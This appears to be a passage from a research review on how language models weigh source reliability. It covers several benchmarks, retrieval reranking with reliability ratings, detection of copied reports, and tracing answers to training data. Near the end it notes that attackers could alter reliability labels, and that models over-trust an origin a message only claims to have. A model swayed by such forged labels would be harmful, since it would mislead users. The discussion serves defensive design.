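The benchmark also gave models a reason to discount the source. The researchers assigned claims to outlets at random, so a respected newspaper was wrong as often as a fringe website, and four of the five multipliers made the claim false. A model that knows the answer is right to ignore the outlet. But the source should matter when a model knows little about the subject, as with many of the benchmark's older economic statistics.

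A user's report of what a newspaper said is also hearsay. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers either told two smaller models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement or showed them the claim as a retrieved snippet. Neither change made a significant difference.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgment

A model may have low source discernment because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To separate these causes, the researchers asked models to rate an outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer, and told them to change their answers more for reliable outlets.

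The models' ratings of how reliable outlets were correlated moderately with the outside scores (0.41) and with the size of the change (0.46). The models therefore misjudged many outlets and followed their own ratings only some of the time, even when told to use them.

The 0.46 correlation may be too favourable. If an outlet's real reliability affected the changes only through the model's rating, its correlation with them should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but the measured correlation was 0.089. This is possibly because the model saw the claim before it rated the outlet. If it doubted the claim, it may have given the outlet a low rating and then kept its own answer, which would raise the correlation between ratings and changes even if the model knew nothing about the outlet.

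Asking for a rating still improved source discernment. Telling models to treat their first answer as a prior belief and the outlet's claim as new evidence also improved it, but made them abandon correct answers more often. Asking models to check whether their first answer was right improved correct defence, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the measures of truth discernment.

### Strong preferences between sources

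Models often choose between texts based on the named source rather than the content. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. If the models had judged only the content, they would have picked each source about half the time. Instead, the larger models strongly preferred some sources, and their preferences were similar across models.

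In a more realistic test, the models chose among three real articles on each of 3,855 events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

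Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied what happens when two documents contradict each other. They invented both the facts and the sources, so a model could have no earlier opinion of either. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of answer A:

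SP = P(A | both tables with their sources) − P(A | both tables without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.8 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, SP is 0.3. The researchers tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers.

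These rankings resemble common human judgments, but they are crude because a government agency may have a motive to mislead, and an individual may be the only witness. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still usually chose one of the two answers, although the evidence didn't settle the question.

Image-reading models show a similar effect. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made pictures of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. Their main model's credibility ratings for eight well-known outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sites. This is much higher than the 0.41 in Learn2Discern, but eight outlets leave a wide margin of error, and telling the *New York Times* from the *National Enquirer* is easier than ranking 132 outlets, many of them obscure.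 The newspaper's name also influenced the ratings more than signs of good or bad evidence in the article did.

Such preferences can lead to worse choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They then compared pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68 percent of the time if that item came from a site the model preferred and the better item came from a site it tended to avoid. If the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2 percent of the time. Both figures are medians across models and types of search. Some of the preference may be sensible, because the requirements were checked only against the short text in the search results, and a good shop has other advantages.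 But changing only the name of the site also changed how often a model chose an item.

### How both results can be true

Khan and colleagues found fairly strong preferences in GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B, but both models scored close to zero on source discernment in Learn2Discern. The disagreement therefore isn't simply due to different models, though differences between the tasks could explain it.

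A source can determine which story a model chooses without having much influence on it. When two equally good stories differ only in the outlet's name, even a slight preference for one outlet will settle the choice every time. In Learn2Discern, the model weighs a claim against its own first answer. Its confidence in that answer and the claim's plausibility can easily outweigh the same slight preference.

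A strong preference for some sources shows discernment only if those sources are more reliable. Khan and colleagues measured whether models consistently favoured some outlets, not whether those outlets were more accurate. A model that always chose the more popular outlet would have very strong preferences but would show little discernment on a benchmark that varies popularity and reliability separately.

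Popularity seems to matter in practice. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chatbots that search the web tend to cite sites with better Tranco rankings than those in their search results as a whole. The study calls these sites more authoritative, but Tranco measures popularity. A small town's website like Aldham's would rank very low, even though the town is the best source on its own water notice.

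Telling a government agency from an anonymous user takes only general knowledge, but ranking real news outlets requires knowing something about each one. Models may use information about a source when the prompt supplies it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the higher the accuracy record a prompt gave a source, the more often models accepted its answer. Models also followed false claims more often when the source seemed credible.

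The SMeL Test offers some evidence that comparing sources is easier than judging one alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and used them in three tasks:

- The model sees one untrustworthy document among irrelevant pages and should answer "I don't know" instead of copying from it.
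- The model sees a good and a bad document that disagree, and should give the good one's answer.
- The model writes a factual summary from a good and a bad document, and should leave out anything found only in the bad one.

Although the prompts warned the models to disregard untrustworthy sources, every model given only a bad document answered from it more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models were much better at favouring a good document when it contradicted the bad one. When someone asks a chatbot about an obscure subject, however, it may be more common for the model to have only a bad source.

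Models that reason at length before answering did better on all three tasks, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then use it. Larger models in the same family did not reliably do better than smaller ones. All the models had more trouble with pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. Both articles in each pair were written like news, so the models may have relied partly on style in the other tests.

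No study has yet given the same models both kinds of task with the same sources. Such a study could ask a model to choose between two outlets and then measure how far each outlet alone changes its answer. If the preferred outlet also produced larger changes, the published results would differ mostly because the researchers measured the effect differently.

### Newer models and a source's past record

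More recent models vary widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short invented cases in which two observers disagreed about a fact. They told the models that one observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far each model's choices shifted. In a separate prompt, they asked which observer had the better record.

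| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Shift in choices when the records were exchanged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues did not treat either choice as correct, since the prompt never revealed the fact. But probability theory favours the observer with the better record. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and the observers are right 7/8 and 1/2 of the time. If they err independently, the odds in favour of the better observer's answer are

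(7/8 × 1/2) : (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 : 1

With no other evidence, a model should always choose the answer from the source with the better record, so the ideal shift is 100 points. GPT-6 Sol achieved this, while Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record but never used it to choose. Because the test supplied the records, it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol can identify which real news outlets are reliable.

The wording of the prompt matters for some models. With Qwen3.5-27B, an older model, the shift rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts plainly at the end of the prompt. It reached 64.4 points when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing the evidence. A smaller model in the same series, Qwen3.5-9B, never shifted by more than 0.6 points.

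Models also have to notice when several reports come from one original source. If a newspaper and a blog both copied Aldham's notice, a reader would have three documents but only one laboratory result. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Their fine-tuning reduced this effect by up to 79 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

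In Zhang and colleagues' cases, the prompt stated where each report came from, and Qwen3.5-27B handled repetition much better. Its choices moved by only 2.0 points when the same report appeared twice and by 5.7 points when a second person passed on the same observation, but by 58.7 points when the second person's report came from a separate observation. This is good evidence that a model can use information about where reports came from. But a web page that copies another often doesn't say so, and the duplicate removal described earlier can discard the evidence of copying.

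### Impossible statistics among several sources

A source may also seem reliable because of how it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check the statistics that support a claim. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others and described a sensible method. In some threads, that source's statistics were impossible.

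A source might report that a company kept 75 percent of 2,400 customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. With that sample size, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

The researchers measured the source's influence as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure, and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it fully adopted the source's figure. In one thread, the others put retention at about 82 percent and the source put it at 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the source's interval was suspiciously narrow and still settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, which gives an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91.

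Across six models and three subjects, adding valid statistics to the description of a source's method increased the source's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74 percent as much. A careful reader would give impossible statistics no credit and might trust the source less for reporting them.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, at least 95 percent of the reviews identified the impossible interval. Most models also usually caught the implausibly high correlation in the public-health example, though GPT-5.4 did so only 20 percent of the time. No model found the specific flaw in the marketing example more than 23 percent of the time, so part of the 74 percent reflects errors that the models seldom caught even when shown the claim alone. The request for a review may also have helped, since the message threads didn't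 include one.

Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the threads. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. Telling the models to verify the statistics, or giving them a list of specific checks, reduced some models' trust in impossible statistics but usually reduced their trust in valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting made the models more suspicious in general instead of more selective about what they doubted.

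The results for the strongest models are somewhat more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.5 at first hardly distinguished impossible statistics (SPI 0.67) from valid ones (0.68). When told to verify the statistics, it gave clearly more weight to the valid ones (0.63) than to the impossible ones (0.43). With the list of checks, GPT-5.4 also reduced its reliance on impossible statistics much more than on valid ones, but two other models relied on the impossible ones more. The list is also unrealistic, because a user would have to know in advance which errors to look for.

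Archivists likewise treat a complete form and a controlled procedure as reasons to trust a record, but they look for separate evidence that someone followed the procedure. In these threads, a paragraph describing a good method was often enough to persuade a model.

### Trust that depends on the subject

Learn2Discern gives each news outlet a single reliability score, whatever the question is about. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a website about medicines deserves more trust on drugs than on films, but nobody has scores by subject for large numbers of sites. Similarly, the accountant's list in Jenkinson's lecture is better evidence for the date of a play than for honest spending.

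Models already favour some sources more on certain subjects than on others. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent when it was computer vision.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how much a source's good record on one subject raises a model's trust in it on another. Each prompt described an invented village where two people forecast the river's level every week. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The model rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a statement was to be true when one of the two endorsed it. Some statements were new river forecasts. Others attributed a local event to a natural or spiritual cause, such as a summer fever caused by goat pens or by the spirits of a burial ground.

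All six models rated new river forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when the better forecaster made them. For natural causes, five of the models still favoured the better forecaster, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. For spiritual causes, the difference was at most 5.8 points. This could be partly because the models found spiritual explanations so unlikely that no endorsement would help. Guan therefore repeated the test in a village where everyone believes spirits exist, which made the spiritual explanations more plausible. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

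The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, used the record almost only for river forecasts. This may be too strict, but the other models may be too generous, since predicting a river's level well is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever. The experiment doesn't establish how much trust should carry over, because the events have no true causes.

The forecasters' accounts of their methods also mattered. When two forecasters had the same record of 18 correct weeks, the one who credited a river spirit had less influence on the models' judgments of natural causes than the one who said they read a measuring post. An archivist would also ask how someone obtained their information, but neither forecaster gave evidence of having used the method they described.

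Guan's other tests show that a model's idea of the right expert can be superficial. People in 24 countries had rated vague New Age statements as more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, but most of the models favored the spiritual leader. Guan then rewrote the statements with words from physics. The new statements were just as meaningless, but the models mostly switched to the scientist because they were matching the speaker to the vocabulary.

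## How retrieval systems can use source reliability

Many of the models in these tests could identify the better source but didn't consistently give it more weight. Developers of a retrieval system don't have to rely on the model for this, because ordinary software fetches the documents and can use a rating of each source to choose them, rank them and weigh their conflicting answers. The software can also pass the ratings to the model as labels.

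### Choosing and ranking documents

A retrieval program usually ranks documents by similarity, a number that measures how close a document's meaning is to the question's. A false but well-written page about vaccines can therefore rank as high as a clinical guideline. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the similarity by a rating:

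score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document and λ(s) is the rating for the document's source type, s. The ratings were set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A government page with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.54, so it ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.45.

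The program fetches the 15 most similar documents, reorders them, and returns five. A document ranked sixteenth by similarity is left out, however high its source's rating.

The test collection had 120 health documents, including ten false ones written to resemble the test questions. The system returned five results for each of ten questions, 50 in total. With the ratings, the number of relevant results rose from 24 to 36, raising precision from 0.48 to 0.72. The number of false results fell only from 16 to 14, and on two questions it rose from one to two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the ratings lowered the rank of harmless blogs and posts that had been above the false documents.

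This was also an easy test, because the false documents were correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-written. False documents labelled as coming from a better source were harder to keep out. The experiment used only ten questions and had no significance test, so it is weak evidence that ratings protect a system from misinformation.

The formula also depends on recognising the source. Aldham's water notice would get 0.90 if the program identified the site as a town government's, but 0.35, less than any blog, if it didn't. A signed credential could help identify the publisher, but someone would still have to choose the rating.

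### Estimating reliability from agreement

Nobody can rate every website by hand. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Their system searches each source separately and has a language model answer from that source's documents alone, or reply "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. Before anyone uses the system, it works through a set of fact-checking questions:

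1. Give every source a weight of v = 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accept the answer with the largest total.
3. For each source, calculate ŵ, the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Set v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

To answer a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote. In one example with six sources, two gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. The two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.48. The source for 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system correctly answered 2017.

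Stopping at four sources saves a lot of computing. With 1,000 simulated sources, a system that stopped at four processed 99 percent less text than one that consulted them all, and its accuracy was 76.8 percent instead of 78.0 percent. Accuracy fell to 68.9 percent when the system chose the four most reliable sources without checking that they had anything relevant.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimated shares of true claims were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 according to fact-checkers. These are good estimates, but the news results may well have included the fact-checks themselves. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to check a claim against.

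The method treats a source as reliable if it agrees with the others, and its first round is a plain majority vote. It doesn't check for copying, so if most of the sources copied one false story, they would win that vote and gain weight, while the sources that had it right would lose weight.

### A yes-or-no example

Suppose a system has to decide whether a claim is true, starting from even odds. One source that is right 90 percent of the time supports the claim, while three sources that are each right 60 percent of the time contradict it.

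Each report multiplies the odds of its answer by the source's chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. That factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the good source and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each of the others. If the three are independent, the odds of yes to no are

9 : (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 9 : 3.375, or a 73 percent chance of yes.

If two of the three copied the third, they count as one report:

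9 : 1.5 = 6 : 1, or an 86 percent chance of yes.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The ratings are correct for this kind of question, and each source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.
- Each source would have published its answer either way.
- In the first case, one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
- In the second case, the copiers added nothing of their own, not even a check.

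Counting the copies as independent lowers the estimated chance that the answer is yes by 13 percentage points. Offsetting that through ratings alone would mean raising the good source's rating from 90 to about 95 percent. If six copies are counted as independent, the chance falls to 44 percent, and the system answers no even though every rating is correct. A system therefore needs records of copying as much as it needs ratings.

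The weights also have to suit the question. Hwang and colleagues set N to the number of sources because each source might give a different answer, but they note that N can be smaller. With N = 4 in this example, the good source gets a weight of 2.6 and the others get 4.2 together, so the result is no. With N = 2, the number of possible answers, the good source gets 0.8 and the others get 0.6 together, so the result is yes.

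Copying is often partial. Two newspapers might both rewrite Aldham's notice, and one might also telephone the laboratory. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models this with a correlation between reports that runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for exact copies. If the correlation in the example is 0.3, the three reports count as about 1.7 independent ones under this model, and the chance of yes is about 82 percent.

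A further test added an instruction to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly, which made their estimates worse when reports from the same source had independent errors. The instruction also worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates in that case, but improved them when the reports were exact copies. A useful record of copying would therefore also include what each later report added.

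### Finding out who copied whom

Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 percent of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, mostly because the outlets used the same news agency or had the same owner. Search assistants often present such pages as separate support. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers by Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check, and found that a third cited several pages that all went back to the same original evidence.

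Software can detect some copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake. If two independent sources are each 80 percent accurate and there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, the probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 / 100, or one in 2,500.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, used this idea to work out who wrote each book from listings at 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 books against their covers. A plain vote among the stores got 71 right. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79, discounting suspected copies raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. On this data, discounting suspected copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. Dong and colleagues warn that the software must look for copying from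 the first round, because otherwise a widely copied source can win the vote and the software will then treat its mistakes as true. The agreement method described earlier has this weakness.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that shared mistakes don't help detect copying when sources copy from a good source. Shared mistakes are also weak evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Two independent sources that are each right 60 percent of the time will both give the wrong answer 16 percent of the time.

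A retrieval system can detect reprints by comparing their wording. The detector that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies but none that a language model had reworded. Comparing names, dates and figures instead caught up to 91 percent of the reworded copies, but only 17 percent of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can always tell from the reports alone whether they were copied or came from separate observations, because the reports can be identical in both cases. The system therefore needs a record of where each report came from.

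Once the software has found the copies, it can remove them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave four models only one report from each group of copies. The models' acceptance rate fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied false claims and by at most 4.2 points for true ones. Telling a model about the copying had less predictable effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of false claims about invented people when given a single report. When given three copies with a note that they were one source, it accepted no claims, true or false. It apparently treated the note as a warning, so removing copies seems safer than telling the model about them.

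### Labels in the prompt

A system can also rate each source and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Having the model rate the sources itself seems to help little. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Labels from outside the model have a stronger effect, though it isn't always the effect developers want.

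Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, measured this effect with a test called TRUSTSWAP. The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its web domain and a reliability label of high, medium, low or unknown. It then gives three outputs:

- a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide
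- its confidence in the verdict, from 0 to 1
- whether it needs to search for more evidence

The researchers swap the high and low labels, change nothing else, and run the model again. They think the labels should affect confidence and search, but only the evidence should decide the verdict.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also tested Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. The 1,584 test claims came from three datasets, which covered general, disputed and scientific claims. Combining these datasets with two prompts gave six settings.

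Confidence and search each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. For example, when the swap lowered the labels in the main setting, the trained 4B model's confidence fell by 7.3 points and its requests for more evidence rose by 6.7 points.

Among claims on which the model was at least 70 percent confident before or after the swap, the Qwen3 models also changed 4 to 23 percent of their verdicts, depending on the setting, and Veri-R1 changed 16 to 50 percent. Most of these changes were between a definite verdict and "not enough evidence", and the rest were reversals between "supports" and "refutes". The table gives the results for the main setting, real-world claims with a neutral prompt.

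| Model | Verdicts changed (%) | Of which reversed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, also trained on swapped labels | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, also trained on swapped labels | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 |

Telling models in the prompt not to let a label change the verdict raised the rate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For the trained 4B model in the table, it rose from 8.9 to 20.0 percent. Nearly all of the verdict changes were to or from "not enough evidence", and the same prompt also advised models not to commit themselves when only low-rated sources were available. The two instructions conflicted, so this is weak evidence that a clearer prompt would fail.

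At 8B, reinforcement learning increased the rate in all six settings and in all five training runs, although the scoring didn't refer to the labels. In the main setting, the whole increase came from abstentions, since reversals became less common. At 4B, the effect was small and inconsistent. The training data may have contributed, because every training claim with a low-rated source was false. But this doesn't fully explain the increase, because it should have taught the models to refute such claims rather than abstain.

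As a remedy, Su and colleagues trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. At the 4B size, this reduced the rate of changed verdicts by a relative 7 to 35 percent in four of the six settings, with no loss of accuracy. The models' confidence and searches still changed with the labels. The benefit also held when the researchers removed the labels altogether, so the models had learned more than to ignore a swap.

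With the remedy, labels caused the 4B models to abstain less often but to reverse their verdicts just as often. Of the 29 claims whose verdicts had changed in at least four of five earlier training runs, 23 still changed in every run. For the 8B models, the average reduction was 0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 2.2-point fall to a 1.3-point rise, so the remedy may have had no effect. Su and colleagues trained the 8B models at a quarter of the learning rate they used for the 4B models, which may have weakened the effect, but they did not test this.

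### Should a label be able to change the verdict?

Su and colleagues give two reasons for their rule. First, reliability labels come from the system's developers rather than from the evidence, and can be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. Second, keeping the verdict fixed "loses no information" because the model can express doubt through its confidence and its request for more evidence.

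Source reliability can change a model's verdict, not just its confidence, when sources contradict each other without giving evidence. Suppose one source states that Aldham's sample was clean, another states that it wasn't, and neither gives details that would show which is right. If the first source is right 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the chance that the sample was clean is 86 percent. If their ratings are swapped, it is 14 percent. A model that only lowered its confidence after the swap would still report that the sample was clean, despite assigning that a 14 percent chance.

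The rule works better when the sources agree. If a single source's rating drops from 90 to 60 percent, its answer is still the more likely one, so reversing it would be a mistake. Abstaining could be sensible, and Su and colleagues accept that it may be preferable for a system that passes undecided claims to human fact-checkers. The rule also works better when a document includes evidence that readers can check, such as a calculation, because an unreliable source can still do a sum correctly.

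Some of the reversals in TRUSTSWAP may therefore have been reasonable. For the trained 4B model, 74 percent of reversals occurred when at least one source had a high label and none had a low one. Su and colleagues argue that no weighting by reliability could explain these, since the swap lowers every high label together. But the swap leaves medium labels unchanged, so if a high-rated source supported a claim and a medium-rated one contradicted it, the medium-rated source would now have the higher rating, and a careful reader would change sides.

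One example in TRUSTSWAP is a claim that people did not practise social distancing at the politician John Lewis's funeral. When a Facebook page's reliability label changed from low to high, the model switched its verdict from "supports" to "refutes". TRUSTSWAP counts this as a failure, even though "refutes" was correct.

The security argument is harder to answer. If verdicts can depend on labels, anyone who can alter the labels can change the verdicts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found that models give extra authority to an origin that a message merely claims to have. A system that uses labels to settle conflicts between bare statements should therefore take them from a protected list and never from the documents. If it can't protect the list, the stricter rule is safer, even though it will sometimes give the less likely answer. Training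 on swapped labels enforces the stricter rule everywhere, so it would be a poor choice for a system that mostly deals with conflicting testimony.

### Who assigns the ratings

The reliability labels in TRUSTSWAP came from three sources. The researchers first used their own list of about 150 domains, with government sites, scientific journals and news agencies rated high, mainstream news medium, and tabloids and social media low. For sites not on that list, they used about 6,100 ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They labeled any remaining .gov or .edu sites based on the domain ending and marked all others unknown.

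Such a list gives everything on a site the same label, so a resident's claim in Aldham's meeting minutes would get a high label and a laboratory result posted on social media would get a low one.

A mistaken rating can spread when someone trains a model on it. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to score the reliability of web text, using more than 140,000 articles. Each website's starting score was a blend of ratings from three services:

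0.4 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

Each article inherited its website's score, which blended ratings from three services. The researchers lowered the score for articles they had deliberately damaged, for example by replacing words with their opposites. Blending corrects a mistake that one service makes but not one that all three share. If all three underrate a site by 0.2, every undamaged article from it enters training with a score 0.2 too low, and the model may learn to mark down other sites that write in the same way. The main test used articles from websites outside the training data, but their scores came from the same process, so the test couldn't expose a shared mistake.

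Using ratings to rank sources can also make mistaken ratings hard to correct. In one experiment, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted their ratings after each question according to whether the retrieved documents had been useful. Ratings rose for government and peer-reviewed sources, while blogs, users' posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources kept their starting ratings because they never reached the top five. A good website with a poor rating would seldom rank high enough for its rating to improve. If the system also uses the rating to weigh answers and write labels, the mistake affects those as well as the ranking.

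People can disagree about a rating even when they agree on the facts. Services that rate websites may judge political bias as well as factual accuracy, and a reader can accept that an outlet made ten errors last year but reject the claim that it is biased. Su and colleagues say that one reason to keep ratings out of verdicts is that people dispute them. Estimating reliability from agreement among sources avoids the need to choose a rating service, but it is unfair to a small publisher that is the first to report something true.

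A developer can reduce these disputes by using a measured error rate for the relevant subject wherever one exists, and by leaving judgements of bias out of the calculation. The yes-or-no example needs such a rate because neither "high" nor a hand-set 0.95 is a probability. The developer could also record who issued each rating, when and on what evidence. An outlet that objected could then challenge specific details, and if the rating turned out to be wrong, the developer could find every answer that depended on it.

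## Tracing a model's answer back to its source

The developer of a retrieval system can log the documents in each prompt, but no such log exists when a model answers from what it learned in training. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's weights don't link back to the training text. Researchers therefore try to reconstruct the link afterwards or train the model to report it.

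### Why a stored answer has no single source

Training on each document adjusts the same weights, so the probability of an answer reflects all of the model's training text. Text that never states a fact can still make the model more likely to state it. Suppose a model's answer is that Aldham lifted its boil-water notice. That answer may come from the town's page, a newspaper's copy of it, and hundreds of other towns' notices, most of which were also lifted.

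In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model depends on the sentences that state a fact. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained a second without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless the name was very common. Across 3,221 facts, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent.

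The net change is smaller than the number of facts lost because the second model also got some facts right that the first had missed. The first model answered about 660 of the facts correctly and the second got 261 of those wrong, so it still got roughly 60 percent of them right after the removal. The model could probably guess some of them from related text, and the filter may have missed unusual wordings. The researchers also trained each model only once, and two models trained on the same text would differ on some facts anyway.

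Someone who asks where an answer came from could therefore mean three different things:

- Which document supports the answer, by stating it or giving good reason to believe it?
- Which document caused the answer, in the sense that the model would have been less likely to give it without training on that document?
- Which document does the model name?

The source that supports an answer, the source that caused it, and the source the model names can differ even in a simple case. Aldham's notice supports the answer about the water. But if the developers removed duplicates and kept only the newspaper's copy, the town's page can't have caused the answer. The model might name the regional health office as its source, because such offices often issue this kind of advice.

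### Searching the training text

The most direct method takes a model's answer and the complete training text, and returns passages that match. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a system for OLMo, the open models of the Allen Institute for AI. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, and make each one as long as possible.
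2. Keep the rarest stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long stretches with unusual words count as rare.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Users can open each document and, for most web pages, see the original address.

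Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's answer doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and isn't evidence that the answer is true. For example, the words "tap water in Aldham is safe to drink again" might appear on a page that denies the claim.

Exact matching also misses facts stated in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and in passages of more than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. *LMEnt* instead labelled the people, places and things mentioned in its training text, so a search for Aldham can find relevant passages however the writer phrased them.

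### DataDignity's test of support

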